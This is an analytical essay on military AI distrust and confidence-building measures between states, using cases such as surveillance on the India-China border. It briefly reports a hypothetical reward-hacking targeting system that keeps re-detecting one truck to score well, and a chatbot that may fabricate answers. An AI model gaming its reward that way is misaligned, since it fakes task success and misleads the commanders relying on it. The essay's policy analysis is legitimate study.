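# Using Concrete Cases to Find Sources of Distrust in Military AI and Choose Confidence-Building Measures

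## Trust, distrust and confidence-building measures in military AI

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces use for any task, from finding spare parts to guiding weapons. States, companies and soldiers distrust it for different reasons. Governments have so far responded mainly with general principles. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, a white paper from a Harvard study group, lists five that the US Department of Defense adopted in 2020 and six that NATO adopted in 2021. Both lists include reliability and traceability. But a general principle like reliability does not explain why a particular government or soldier distrusts a particular system. In 2024, researchers at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), an autonomous institute within the United Nations, proposed also looking at concrete use cases. A use case is a specific system doing a specific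 task for specific users in a specific setting. Studying one may show where distrust comes from, and so what might ease it. Between states, the remedy is often a confidence-building measure (CBM), a usually voluntary step, such as a notification or a hotline, by which states reduce uncertainty about each other's intentions and conduct.

### What armed forces use AI for

Ukraine, in the fifth year of a full-scale war, uses AI in most parts of its military work. Its forces use it in intelligence, to analyse data on Russian missile attacks. Hunder (2026) reported in *Ukraine’s defense AI chief predicts ‘new paradigm’ of warfare* that they also use it in command, to help plan operations, and in weapons, to fly drones at targets, although pilots still fly most drones. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the defence ministry's AI centre, wants to build a single system that recommends battlefield decisions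 at every level from the frontline unit to strategic command. Such software, which analyses data and recommends actions but leaves the formal decision to a person, is called a decision-support system.

Logistics attracts less attention. The US Army is piloting AIAM, a maintenance tool that soldiers can use to look up repair references and parts inventory, and to record faults for a supervisor to vet (Lawrence, 2026, *Army pilots AI-backed maintenance program to digitize manuals, streamline repairs*). The US Marines are testing a "logistics decision engine" for a whole theatre of operations (Hlad, 2026, *Can AI help the Marines simplify sustainment in the Pacific?*). The Belfer Center group dates the first significant American use of military AI to the 1990s, when a planning tool helped the armed forces work out how to move people and supplies.

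Many of these uses involve no weapons. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain and its Implications for International Peace*, Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues (2025) add training simulators, recruitment, medical support and procurement to the list. They also point out that an enemy has reason to attack such back-office systems, since an army cannot mobilise without them. The distrust worth examining may therefore concern systems far removed from weapons.

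### Three types of trust

"Trust in military AI" can mean several things, so people who use the phrase often misunderstand each other. The 2024 UNIDIR policy brief *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, by Afina and Persi Paoli, distinguishes between trust in and among states, trust in the technology, and trust in the people who build, test, command and use it.

Trust among states is roughly the expectation that other governments will use AI responsibly and keep their commitments. It was plainly lacking at a UNIDIR conference in Geneva in March 2025. China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, complained there that the United States was pressing its allies not to sell China advanced semiconductors, and he asked for a clear line on where national security justifies export controls. Marijan (2025), in *Trust by Design?*, recounts the episode. Nothing in the complaint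 turns on whether anybody's AI works, and better testing would do nothing to settle it. (Afina and Persi Paoli also put a public's trust in its own government under this heading, which is a rather different matter.)

Trust in the technology concerns whether a system performs reliably and predictably, and whether it will continue to do so in the conditions where a force intends to use it. Trust tends to fail on the second point. Persi Paoli and colleagues warn that a system that passes its tests in a desert may not work as well in snow. Allies who share models and training data can pass the problem along without noticing. Many models are also opaque, meaning their operators cannot work out why they produced a given output, which makes errors hard to diagnose. Puscas (2022), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, gives a hypothetical example of an extremely serious failure,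 in which the image classifier on a combat drone labels civilian buses as military vehicles and sends that label to a remote command post.

Trust in the people covers operators, the commander's intent, and the developers, testers and vendors behind a system. In October 2026, for example, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of ten officials, each working on a different Pentagon AI project. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's own tenets for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The division that helps teach staff about the tenets had filled three of its ten authorized posts.

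This is thin evidence about the Pentagon as a whole. It covers ten of more than 300 projects, some at an early stage, and most of the officials reported at least first steps towards following the tenets, which are guidance, not rules. But it shows why an outsider would still have grounds for this kind of distrust even if all ten systems worked perfectly, because the doubt is about whether anybody is checking.

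Marijan uses only two categories, trust between states and trust in systems. The third still seems worth keeping, if only because the remedies differ. Hiring seven more staff might address the auditors' concern, but it would not make a classifier more accurate in snow.

Real incidents will often involve more than one type of distrust. Marijan imagines an autonomous drone that strays out of its zone because of a classification error, and a neighbouring state that mistakes the incursion for the start of a wider attack. This is both an engineering problem and a diplomatic one. The original fault is technical, but it is dangerous because neither government expects good faith from the other. Specialists call such an outcome inadvertent escalation, a conflict that worsens through accident or misreading without either side intending it.

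### Too little trust and too much

Some distrust of military AI is worth keeping, because an officer who approves whatever a targeting system recommends may kill the wrong people. But a mechanic who distrusts a sound maintenance tool and ignores it loses time. Marijan therefore argues for calibrated trust, which avoids over-reliance without giving up real benefits.

The best-known example of apparent over-reliance comes from Gaza. Journalists reported that some Israeli operators spent about 20 seconds on each target recommended by an AI system, often only to confirm that the person was male. Marijan cautions that outsiders cannot tell how typical these accounts are, because Israel has not disclosed its procedures. If the accounts are accurate, the operators trusted the system a great deal and checked very little themselves. The tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking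 is called automation bias. In September 2026, witnesses before the US Congress raised a related worry that a human's approval may not be enough to ensure control when AI shortens the time available to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

So the aim cannot simply be more trust. Marijan calls the alternative "assured reliance", meaning reliance based on clear claims about a system, evidence for those claims, and people who answer for them. Persi Paoli and colleagues want testing to give authorities enough evidence-based confidence to approve a system for specific contexts. On this view, no system is trustworthy in general, though someone may have good reason to rely on it for a given task in given conditions.

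Surveys of trust are not much help here. Marijan cites one of 48,000 people in 47 countries in which 54 per cent were wary of trusting AI. Whether that wariness is good or bad depends on whether the systems in question are dependable, which the survey does not measure. A similar doubt applies to Afina and Persi Paoli's suggestion to give more attention to "success stories" of AI in conflict, such as monitoring unexploded munitions, because such stories raise trust whether or not the next system deserves it. They also warn elsewhere in their brief against hype, over-confidence and over-reliance.

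The same is true between states. A government that believes a rival's false assurance is worse off than one that doubts it, so governments need a way to tell which assurances they can trust.

### Confidence-building measures

Confidence-building measures (CBMs) are the standard diplomatic tool for reducing distrust between states. Puscas describes them as voluntary, and flexible enough for states to adopt alone, in pairs or in larger groups. Their purposes include preventing hostilities, averting escalation and building mutual trust. There are several kinds, some dealing with what states possess and others with how they behave.

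An arms control treaty binds its members and typically restricts what they may build, keep or use, while a CBM generally does neither. For example, two states might sign a treaty to give up a certain type of armed drone, whereas with a CBM they would keep the drone and warn each other before a large test. Puscas states that CBMs cannot replace treaties, do not remove the root causes of conflict, and need not limit a country's development of AI. States that would refuse any limit on their AI programmes may therefore still accept a CBM, but critics could object that it can leave the most dangerous systems in place.

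Confidence-building measures (CBMs) developed during the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union took steps to communicate more and make an unintended war less likely. The term entered diplomatic language in 1975 at the Helsinki Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe. Under the first European measures, 35 states exchanged information, notified each other of military activities and let observers attend them, to assure each other that routine exercises were not cover for an attack. More recently, states have drawn up CBMs for outer space and cybersecurity, where, as with AI, much of what matters is hard to see from outside.

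According to Puscas, CBMs usually go wrong because states carry out only the parts that suit them, deceive one another, or change course after a change of government. Because CBMs are not binding, it is also difficult to verify that states are complying, although being voluntary has sometimes made states more willing to join.

Afina and Mannsperger explain in *Benchmark III*, a 2026 UNIDIR report, why a treaty with inspections is not yet possible for AI. AI capabilities lack the physical traces that nuclear tests and nuclear materials leave for inspectors to find. To verify AI capabilities, inspectors would need to see source code, training data and operational logs, which is far more intrusive than anything existing arms control agreements demand. States will not give such access to a rival they do not already trust to some degree. Afina and Mannsperger conclude that trust-building has to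 come before verification.

That sounds circular, given that trust is supposed to rest on evidence. CBMs partly avoid the problem because they can start very small. If a state announces an exercise for a certain week, its neighbours can see whether it takes place as described without reading any code. A record of kept promises is also evidence, although it is evidence of a government's conduct and reveals little about the quality of its software.

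### The Bellagio roundtable and the argument for cases

The proposal to work from cases came out of the first session of the Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics, held at the Bellagio Center in Italy in March 2024. UNIDIR runs the roundtable in partnership with Microsoft, and the session brought together experts from industry, civil society and other fields. The participants settled on six priorities: a shared knowledge base, trust-building, the human element in AI, data practices, life cycle management, and destabilisation. Afina and Persi Paoli wrote up the results for governments preparing for a summit on military AI in Seoul that September. On trust-building, they recommend focusing on "concrete use-cases to identify and address sources of distrust".

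The brief gives no procedure for picking a case, working out which of the three types of trust has failed in it, and then choosing a remedy. It recommends, sensibly enough, that states identify evidence-based red lines, clarify how existing law applies, give companies and militaries incentives to comply with agreed norms, and set up ways to monitor compliance. It also suggests tabletop exercises that would bring together soldiers, officials, companies and civil society, which is perhaps the closest it comes to a method.

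Two years later, Afina and Mannsperger made a fuller argument for cases. Drawing on the Geneva conference of March 2025, they hold that high-level principles become "testable only when grounded in specific contexts and use cases". For example, almost every government can agree that military AI should be reliable, but nobody can check a system against that principle without specifying the task, the conditions and the error rate. A wrong part number from a maintenance tool might waste an afternoon, while one false alarm from an air defence system could mean firing on an airliner. The two systems therefore have different acceptable error rates and need different tests, and different people need convincing. Human control raises the same difficulty, and states also disagree about what it requires.

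At the conference, Naveen Kumar Samuel Kori of the Centre for Public Policy and Good Governance discussed the border between India and China, where the terrain is remote, the territorial claims conflict and clashes have recurred. The AI applications reportedly under consideration there include surveillance drones, facial recognition and software that tries to predict incidents. A misidentification that would be a nuisance elsewhere could be serious on this border, because comparatively little may set off an escalation. Kori proposed a bilateral mechanism for AI-related issues at the border, covering both technical and legal questions. This was his own idea, and the two governments had not agreed to it. But it is a fairly specific measure that follows from the conditions on this border, and starting from the general principle that AI should be accurate probably would not have led anyone to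 it.

Afina and Mannsperger also argue that governments should look at cases early, because changing a system that is already part of doctrine and procurement costs much more than building the requirement in at the design stage.

The report argues persuasively that a principle needs a context before anyone can test compliance with it. It offers less support for the broader claim that studying cases will reduce distrust between governments. Its evidence consists of conference talks and regional examples, with no comparison between discussions that began from cases and those that began from principles. The report does not suggest dropping principles, without which a case study would have no standard for judging a system.

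The choice of cases also matters. International debate has grown largely out of talks on lethal autonomous weapons, and Afina and Mannsperger worry that this history leaves other uses of military AI unexamined, or even creates the impression that those uses need no rules. In their example, an AI-assisted intelligence system produces a wrong assessment that contributes to a policy decision with serious humanitarian consequences. A set of cases limited to weapons would miss this kind of failure.

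## Choosing which use cases to examine

Armed forces use AI for far more tasks than any two governments could examine one by one, and the use cases chosen largely determine which kinds of distrust the exercise can find. A study of target recommendation may reveal doubts about operators who approve recommendations too quickly, but it will probably reveal nothing about warship crews misreading each other at sea.

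### A general map of risks

Governments could map the full range of risks before choosing use cases. UNIDIR published such a map, Puscas's *AI and International Security*, in 2023 as groundwork for later talks on CBMs. It divides the risks into those concerning the technology and those concerning international security. The technology risks are unintended failures, deliberate attacks on a system, and problems in how people work with it. The international security risks are miscalculation (such as a decision to use force based on a faulty intelligence report), escalation, and proliferation, which means the spread of AI itself or of weapons that AI helps people make.

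The map is good at showing faults that very different systems share, including some that an analyst who knew only one system might never think to look for. One is brittleness, where an algorithm performs well in the conditions its training covered but fails outside them. A program trained on thousands of images of ships may still miss a ship in unusual weather. Another is reward hacking, where a system scores well without doing its intended task. Puscas imagines a target-recognition system, rewarded for detecting military trucks, that circles a small area and detects the same truck repeatedly.

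But the map does not help anyone choose. It has a single entry for brittleness, which covers both a system that orders spare parts and one that watches for missiles. Puscas states that her report does not prioritise the risks, and she leaves the design of CBMs to the parties concerned. There are also other reasonable ways to divide the subject. She mentions a taxonomy from RAND, an American research organisation, that separates ethical and legal, operational, and strategic risks, and a British one that follows the stages of a system's life.

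To show how brittleness could lead to conflict, Puscas describes something very like a use case. Her drone, like Marijan's, crosses a border by mistake, but she places it on a surveillance flight over mountains, lakes and settlements near a contested border, at a time of high tension. Most of the danger comes from the border and the tension, neither of which is part of the general category.

So the map probably works best as a checklist. Governments that already have a shortlist can use it to see whether they have left out, say, deliberate attacks on AI systems.

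### Sorting military AI into types

A shortlist needs different kinds of use cases. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that debates about "military AI" go wrong because people assume that an objection to one type of system applies to the rest. The paper sorts the systems into four families.

| Family | Types | Examples | A typical worry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision support | Intelligence processing; target recommendation | Software that translates and summarises intercepted Russian speech; Israel's Lavender, which ranks people as possible targets | People defer to the output |
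| Autonomous weapons | "Last mile" autonomy; full mission autonomy; swarms | A Ukrainian module that guides a drone to its target after jamming cuts the operator's link; an AI pilot tested in a Gripen fighter | The weapon picks the wrong target or behaves unpredictably |
| Process optimisation | Predictive maintenance; mission support; research and development | Automated aerial refuelling; AI that looks for unconventional strategies in wargames | The system copes badly with changes that an enemy brings about |
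| Military bureaucracy | Policy, personnel and purchasing; everyday office work | GAMECHANGER, a search tool for Pentagon policies; chatbots that draft reports | The software alters a legal term or makes something up |

They support their argument by comparing use cases within and between these families. Facial recognition raises the familiar worry about ethnic bias based on appearance. Software that monitors radio traffic hardly raises that worry, but a poorly trained version could flag a harmless local expression as suspicious. Target recommendation lets a commander hand over much of the judgement about whom to kill. With a last-mile weapon, a human has usually made that judgement already, and the main question is whether the weapon will hit the intended target.

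Even systems built on the same technology can have different problems. GAMECHANGER uses a large language model mainly to find documents, so it avoids many of the problems of tools that write text. The German armed forces use iFinder, which also generates answers. Its maker claims it cannot fabricate answers because it works from validated data. Wood and colleagues think this is almost certainly false, since the model still produces likely text, which may not match the documents.

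One of their weaker arguments concerns a South Korean anti-tank missile, whose developers trained its algorithm on more than 800,000 images. They calculate that these images would make less than ten hours of film and ask whether that is enough for a weapon. The comparison is loose because consecutive frames of a film are nearly identical, whereas developers can select still images for variety, as they partly concede. Their general point still holds, so two governments that have settled their doubts about one type of system should not assume that they have settled them for another.

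Wood and colleagues classify systems, however, and to save space they leave out where and how armed forces use them. They acknowledge that whether a use is permissible usually depends more on context than on the system. For example, using a drone with last-mile autonomy over a Ukrainian trench is a different use case from using the same drone over the border between India and China. The families also overlap, and cyber operations have no obvious place in them. An analyst can use the types to ensure that the candidate cases vary, but then has to add the users, setting and rival for each.

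### Three ways to rank the candidates

Melanie Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* proposes three methods for deciding which causes of an "AI-powered military crisis", and which responses to it, to govern first. She defines this as a crisis between states that begins with the failure or use of an AI-enabled military system, and divides it into four phases, from initiation to response. She wants the American and Chinese governments to agree on these priorities. Sisson takes part in a Track II dialogue that the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run since 2019. Track II dialogues are unofficial talks between experts from rival states, meant to inform their governments.

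One method is to rank use cases by risk, which is the probability of an event multiplied by the seriousness of its harm. Insurers can do this for house fires because they have long records of them. No comparable records exist for AI-powered crises, and Sisson says there is no widely accepted way to estimate the probability of even a broad category of them. Sun Chenghao, a fellow at Tsinghua who wrote one of three replies to her essay, agrees and suggests that militaries log AI errors by their nature and effect. Such logs might eventually supply some of the missing data, but only if militaries were willing to share them.

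Another method is to count scenarios. For each category of system, such as surveillance or cyber tools, analysts list the foreseeable ways a technical failure or a government's use of the system could start a crisis, and categories with longer lists get more weight. Sisson's own objection is that nobody can foresee every scenario, so the weights are incomplete. The count also depends on how finely analysts divide the scenarios, and they are likely to think of more scenarios for systems that already worry them.

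The remaining method is to rank use cases by technical maturity, starting with those closest to military use. This requires less guesswork about crises, but it still relies on forecasts of product development, which go out of date. Sun considers it perhaps the most workable of the three, but he worries that an immature technology may suddenly come into use while everyone is studying the mature ones.

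Sisson says governments can factor the severity of civilian harm into any of these methods or leave it out. She sees no reason to be more confident in one method than another, but does not accept this as an excuse for inaction.

Sun proposes a hybrid approach that gives priority to mature applications and keeps monitoring emerging ones. This is sensible, but he does not say what would move a technology from the watch list to the agenda. Without a trigger, such as a first test or a signed contract, the watch list could become a way to avoid awkward subjects.

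Colin Kahl, an American respondent, raises a problem that applies to all the rankings. Even if the two governments agree on what matters most, an outsider can hardly tell which drones or satellites carry AI, and software with military uses may also be on civilian networks. Sharing enough information to reassure a rival could also reveal a weakness to it. An analyst might therefore ask what the other side could observe about each candidate use case.

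The methods also measure danger rather than distrust, and a fairly harmless system could cause a great deal of suspicion between the two governments while a dangerous one causes none. A ranking meant to find sources of distrust also needs to include who distrusts each system now and what they have said or done about it.

### A worked example

Suppose two governments score four candidate use cases. The figures below are invented to illustrate the arithmetic. Seriousness is scored from 1 to 1,000, and the rank under each method is in brackets.

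| Case (all figures invented) | Chance of a crisis in ten years | Seriousness | Risk score | Foreseeable scenarios | Years until routine use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in nuclear warning | 0.5% | 1,000 | 5 (1st) | 4 (4th) | 6 (4th) |
| Automated cyber operations | 10% | 40 | 4 (2nd) | 14 (1st) | 2 (3rd) |
| Uncrewed vessels meeting at sea | 30% | 10 | 3 (3rd) | 11 (2nd) | 1 (2nd) |
| AI that recommends targets | 5% | 20 | 1 (4th) | 6 (3rd) | 0 (1st) |

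Each method ranks a different case first. Nuclear warning is first by risk and last by the other two methods, while target recommendation is last by risk and first by maturity.

The rankings are also easy to change. If the chance of a nuclear-warning crisis is 0.05 per cent instead of 0.5 per cent, its risk score falls from 5 to 0.5 and it drops from first place to last. Nobody has the evidence to say which figure is closer to the truth. The ranking by number of scenarios depends on how analysts divide them. Splitting each encounter at sea into a daytime and a night-time version would double the 11 scenarios to 22 and put uncrewed vessels first.

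If the governments multiply the number of scenarios by seriousness, the results change again. Nuclear warning scores 4,000, cyber operations 560, target recommendation 120 and uncrewed vessels 110. Nuclear warning scores so far above the rest because its seriousness is rated 1,000. That may be right, given what a nuclear war would do. But Afina and Persi Paoli warn against basing red lines on exaggerated fears, and the same caution applies when a single seriousness rating can determine the result.

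Sun gives no cut-off for his hybrid. If it were three years, the governments would examine the other three cases now and put nuclear warning on the watch list. Sun seems to want more than that for nuclear warning. In Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, a collection from Tsinghua, he recommends breaking nuclear weapon systems and conflict scenarios into steps of deployment and decision-making to find the specific risks in each.

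Given all this, the two governments would do better to fill in the table separately and compare their scores than to treat the top score as an answer. Suppose one side gives cyber operations a 10 per cent chance of starting a crisis and the other gives them 1 per cent. The first side may know of an incident that the second does not, or may think worse of the second side's intentions. Either explanation would help show where the distrust lies. Xiao Qian, the other Chinese respondent to Sisson, values the ranking exercise for much the same reason, as a technically grounded way to start a conversation that could reduce misperceptions.

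### Errors in choosing

A scoring method can't make up for a poor list of candidates, because it ranks only the use cases on the list. A common mistake, encouraged by the history of the international debate, is to list only weapons. Afina and Mannsperger argue that uses such as intelligence analysis, logistics, training, and command and control are in several respects more mature and more widespread than autonomous weapons. If so, a ranking by maturity should often put these uses first.

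Another mistake is to consider only crises between great powers. According to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), experts in a US–China dialogue urged their governments to prepare for emergencies in which AI disrupts nuclear command or starts a military cyberattack. Either government might then have only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked. These cases are reasonable for the US and China to examine, but much less useful to most other governments.

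Latin America has no significant conflicts between states, and its armed forces and police worry more about traffickers and armed groups. Afina and Mannsperger report that the AI uses under development or consideration there include border management and drones that monitor ecosystems. In Africa, governments have reportedly used drones and predictive software against insurgents. Small island states mostly buy their AI from abroad, which creates other problems, and an official from Trinidad and Tobago drew attention to what happens when police acquire military surveillance tools. One question is whether a court would accept a facial-recognition system's output as evidence. In such cases, the people with reason for distrust may be a state's own citizens, whose concerns a hotline to a foreign capital would not address.

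Even for the great powers, a list of use cases should cover more than one level of conflict, not only grand crises, because a strategic crisis may well begin with a tactical accident. Qi Haotian of Peking University, writing in the collection by Xiao and colleagues, distinguishes the effects of military AI at three levels. At the tactical level, among individual weapons and platforms, the effects are relatively limited but can spill over. At the level of a whole theatre, faster decisions make it harder to contain an isolated incident. At the strategic level, AI that is good at finding an enemy's nuclear forces could make a weaker state fear losing its own and tempt it to use them first.

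The hardest error to avoid is choosing only use cases that both sides are comfortable discussing. Governments have a strong incentive to choose these cases because they make it easier to hold meetings and publish a joint statement. But governments can do both without learning anything about why they distrust each other.

There is nonetheless a serious argument for starting with less contested uses. Afina and Mannsperger see practical value in building skills there before moving to sensitive ones. One example is a language model that gives UN peacekeepers access to lessons from past missions. Its designers limit it to retrieving and explaining past experience, and keep a human in the decision loop. Two rival governments could examine such a system together without revealing much about their own forces. They would practice agreeing on terms and sharing test results, and a failure would do them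 little harm. Xiao Qian likewise recommends exchanges in low-sensitivity areas such as safety principles and best practices, provided that both sides mark out the areas where cooperation is infeasible and do not keep expanding them. Sun is more cautious about military subjects and would deepen the principles that the two governments already share rather than rush into substantive military talks.

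Findings about one use case may not apply to others. If Wood and colleagues are right that objections to one type of system often fail for another, reassurance about one type should often fail for another too. A government that is satisfied with a peacekeeping archive has learned very little about a rival's missile warning software. The procedure does carry over, and perhaps so does some goodwill between the people who followed it.

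Sensitive subjects may not have to wait. In November 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Afina and Mannsperger give Track II talks part of the credit. The agreement was a statement of principle and neither side had to open a system to inspection, so it does not show that the two could examine a nuclear case in detail. But it suggests that a shared fear of accidents can matter more than how comfortable the two sides are with a subject. *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, makes a similar case for military AI in general, arguing that the two sides could agree to prevent accidents without unrealistic limits on innovation.

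A reasonable compromise is to choose an easy case and a hard one together and agree in advance when work on the hard one will begin. If either government then keeps postponing the hard case, the other will at least know which subject it is avoiding. The hard case should be one in which at least one side already distrusts the other and an accident would hurt both.

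## Taking a use case apart to find the distrust

"AI surveillance on a disputed border" is only a label until somebody works out who depends on the system, who fears it and what exactly each of them doubts. The 2024 UNIDIR brief leaves open how to do this, but other work on military AI supplies most of the pieces of a procedure:

1. Describe the system, its task, its setting and the people it affects, on both sides.
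2. Follow the system from its design to its retirement.
3. Ask at each stage who must rely on whom, for what, and on what evidence.
4. Record each doubt as one about another state, about the technology, or about the people behind it.

The India-China border makes a good trial case because Kori's conference talk already outlines it, from drones, facial recognition and incident prediction to a bilateral mechanism. Afina and Mannsperger's summary adds a warning about hacking but does not identify a particular system or describe an actual misidentification, so the incidents and figures added here are hypothetical.

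### Describing the system and the people around it

The use-case annex to the European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) is a useful model for describing a use case. The agency supports defence cooperation between EU states. A working group from industry, universities and ministries wrote the annex, which covers nine cases, from aerial refuelling to cyber defence. A typical entry explains what the system does, how it affects the mission and the operator, and which people and organisations are involved.

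One entry concerns software that manages a network of radars, cameras and microphones used to watch for hostile drones in a country's airspace. In the scenario, a fault cuts off some of the sensors. Operators who are used to a complete picture must then piece one together by talking to each other, which takes time and could lead to deaths. An analyst who asked only whether the sensors were reliable would probably have missed this problem, because it lies in how people work after the sensors fail. The working group concludes that teams should train both with and without the network, under different combinations of failures.

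The working group sometimes filled in its template mechanically. Its entry on autonomous cyber defence, for example, lists "pilots in the surroundings" among the system's operators. More seriously, the group wrote from the point of view of the system's owner. Only two of the nine entries list opponents among those the system affects. The checklist in the accompanying European Defence Agency white paper includes among the opportunities a greater surprise effect on the opponent, which a neighbouring state would see as a good reason for distrust. Two rival governments could correct for this by each describing the same case and comparing their descriptions.

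A companion case study from the European Defence Agency tells its case as a story. This shows what worries people at a given moment, which a list of them cannot do. A drone operator has to fly her drone over her own troops to reach enemy armoured vehicles. The drone can finish an attack by itself if jamming cuts the link, but its software cannot distinguish friend from foe because both armies use similar equipment. She therefore needs to be certain that the autonomous mode is off until the drone has passed her own side. Later the video cuts out several hundred metres from the target, and she learns of the hit only because a teammate is watching another feed. The analysis then works upwards from the task to the individual, the team, the organisation and the regulator. One finding is that the soldiers below, whom a technical specification would hardly mention, may be uneasy about an armed autonomous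 drone flying over them.

The border case is set on the Line of Actual Control, the disputed line between the Indian and Chinese armies. *Chinese troop deployment along LAC fell in 2025, says defence ministry report* (Hindustan Times, 2026) says the Indian ministry counted ten Chinese combined-arms brigades along the line and ten more further away. *गलवां जैसी झड़प से निपटने की तैयारी* (Amar Ujala, 2026) reports that India's border police have formed a drone platoon in every border battalion and started a course to prepare for clashes like the deadly one at Galwan in 2020. The Indian army chief, General Upendra Dwivedi, named real-time surveillance from many kinds of sensor as a priority in *Army gearing up for a two-and-a-half front challenge*, an interview with Rana (2026). Rajendra Kumar, who runs India's border management department, described AI-driven surveillance and predictive analytics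 to Muskan Jaiswal of Elets News Network, though he was talking about India's borders in general.

These reports are better evidence of the setting than of the AI system, because a drone platoon need not use any AI. The reports are also all Indian, and a Chinese description of the same border would probably differ.

In *Army gearing up for a two-and-a-half front challenge*, Dwivedi said that talks between the two armies had also facilitated grazing and religious activities in the border areas. Herders and pilgrims therefore belong in the description's list of people, since surveillance software could mistake them for soldiers.

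### Following the system from design to retirement

In a policy note, Persi Paoli and Afina (2025) divide the life of a military AI system into ten phases, including pre-design, testing, procurement, operation and decommissioning. A small study may not need all ten, but an analyst who looks only at the moment of use will see, as Afina and Mannsperger put it, at most one link in a longer chain of accountability. Participants at the Geneva conference considered a scenario in which AI-enabled targeting harmed civilians and concluded that more than one actor would probably be responsible.

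Asking who relies on whom, for what, and on what evidence makes a vague unease more specific. The UK MoD's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, a set of British military rules, requires confidence in a system to be in proportion to how heavily people rely on it. The officials who own the risk must also judge the evidence for that confidence throughout the system's life. A doubt is therefore worth recording wherever people rely on a system more than the evidence justifies. This is more complicated between rivals, because neither side chose to rely on the other. Chinese and Indian soldiers each depend on the other side's operators not to mistake a herder for a scout.

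Applied to the border, the question might produce a record like this one:

| Stage | Who relies on whom, and for what | Evidence that would help | Doubt (and type of trust) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Each government relies on the other to keep surveillance drones unarmed | A declaration of what the drones carry | The drones may carry weapons later (states) |
| Development | Operators rely on developers for software that can recognise local people | Error rates for people who live near the line | The software may take herders for soldiers (technology) |
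| Testing | Commanders rely on testers to try the system in snow and thin air | A full test report, including failures | The testers may have skipped the hard conditions (people) |
| Use | A post commander relies on the operator to check an alert before a patrol leaves | A log of accepted and rejected alerts | The operator may pass on every alert (people) |
| Use | Each army relies on the other not to treat an alert as proof of an incursion | A call before the patrol moves | The alert may be a pretext (states) |
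| Retirement | Herders rely on their government to delete images of their faces | An independent audit | The police may keep the images (states) |

The second row builds on Kori's warning about misidentification. The last row is close to a concern in Irungbam's *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in Border Management*, which examines surveillance overreach and democratic accountability on this border. That row counts as trust in states because UNIDIR's category includes trust in a state's own organs. The other rows are hypothetical.

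Some doubts seem to fit under several headings. To sort them, analysts can imagine that the software never makes a mistake. If a doubt disappears, it was about the technology. If it remains but would disappear with different operators, testers or vendors, it was about the people. If it would remain after both changes, it is about the other state. A worry about misidentification usually combines several doubts, which analysts should separate until each fits under one heading.

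The kind of misidentification matters too. Afina and Mannsperger mention misidentification of a force's own assets, civilians, and harmless movements across the border. An army that mistakes its own drone for an intruder may lose the drone, but one that mistakes a harmless crossing for an incursion may send troops towards the other side.

Even accurate software can produce mostly false alarms if real incursions are rare. Suppose a system examines 10,000 sightings of people in a month, ten of which are of soldiers who have crossed the line. The system correctly flags 99 per cent of soldiers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. It will catch about ten soldiers and raise about 100 false alarms, so roughly nine alerts in ten will be wrong. The vendor could still truthfully call the system 99 per cent accurate. An operator might soon stop taking its alerts seriously, while a commander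 who knew only the advertised accuracy might take every one of them seriously.

Records of past incidents partly reflect where patrols happened to be, so prediction software that learns from them may lead an army to send more patrols to the same places. The other army may respond with extra patrols of its own, and any clash that followed would look like a successful prediction. Nothing in the account of Kori's talk suggests that this has happened, but a test on old data would not detect the problem, since it would use the same records.

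### One event with seven possible causes

The life-cycle record shows where doubts arise, and Sisson's model of an AI-powered military crisis shows how one of them could turn into a confrontation. In the initiation phase, a technical failure occurs or a government uses a system in a provocative or dangerous way, knowingly or not. In the action phase, the AI-enabled platform acts. In the effect phase, that action harms civilians, infrastructure, military capabilities or the natural environment. In the response phase, the harmed state may limit the damage at home, engage the military it holds responsible, or retaliate. If it responds with AI-enabled systems, those can also fail or provoke, and the crisis may escalate.

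Sisson lists three kinds of technical failure and four kinds of government use that can start such a crisis. If a surveillance drone crosses the Line of Actual Control and a camera mast at the other side's post stops working, any of these seven causes could explain it.

| Sisson's cause | What might have happened |
|---|---|
| Identifiable error in the AI model | The software confused two ridges and the drone hit the mast. Engineers later found the mistake. |
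| Unidentifiable error in the AI model | The drone hit the mast and nobody can work out why it took that route. |
| Unintentional signal distortion | A solar storm disturbed the drone's navigation. |
| Intentional disruption of function | The government ordered the drone to jam the camera. |
| Intentional destruction of function | The government ordered the drone to ram the mast. |
| Accidental or unauthorised disruption | A local commander jammed the camera without permission. |
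| Accidental or unauthorised destruction | A pilot practising attack runs flew too close. |

The soldiers at the post see the same thing in all seven cases. Sisson points out that other states observe both failures and deliberate uses as actions by a military platform. The logs that might distinguish a failure from a deliberate use belong to the drone's owner. If the error is unidentifiable, even the owner does not know the cause, and its honest statement that it cannot explain the flight will sound evasive. A government that had ordered the attack would also have reason to blame the software. If Colin Kahl is right that outsiders can hardly tell which drones carry AI, the soldiers may not even know that an AI error is a possible explanation.

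So a technical fault can lead states to doubt each other. The two armies will probably interpret the incident based on what they already believe about each other, at least until an investigation is complete, and they may have to respond well before then.

Sisson's list of seven causes has gaps. Kori's case includes the danger that states or non-state actors will hack AI-enabled military systems, and an armed group that took control of the drone would not fit easily under any of them. Sun Chenghao, replying to Sisson, proposes classifying risks by who starts them, with non-state actors as a separate group. He also suggests joint exercises on unintended escalation at land borders, which would suit this case.

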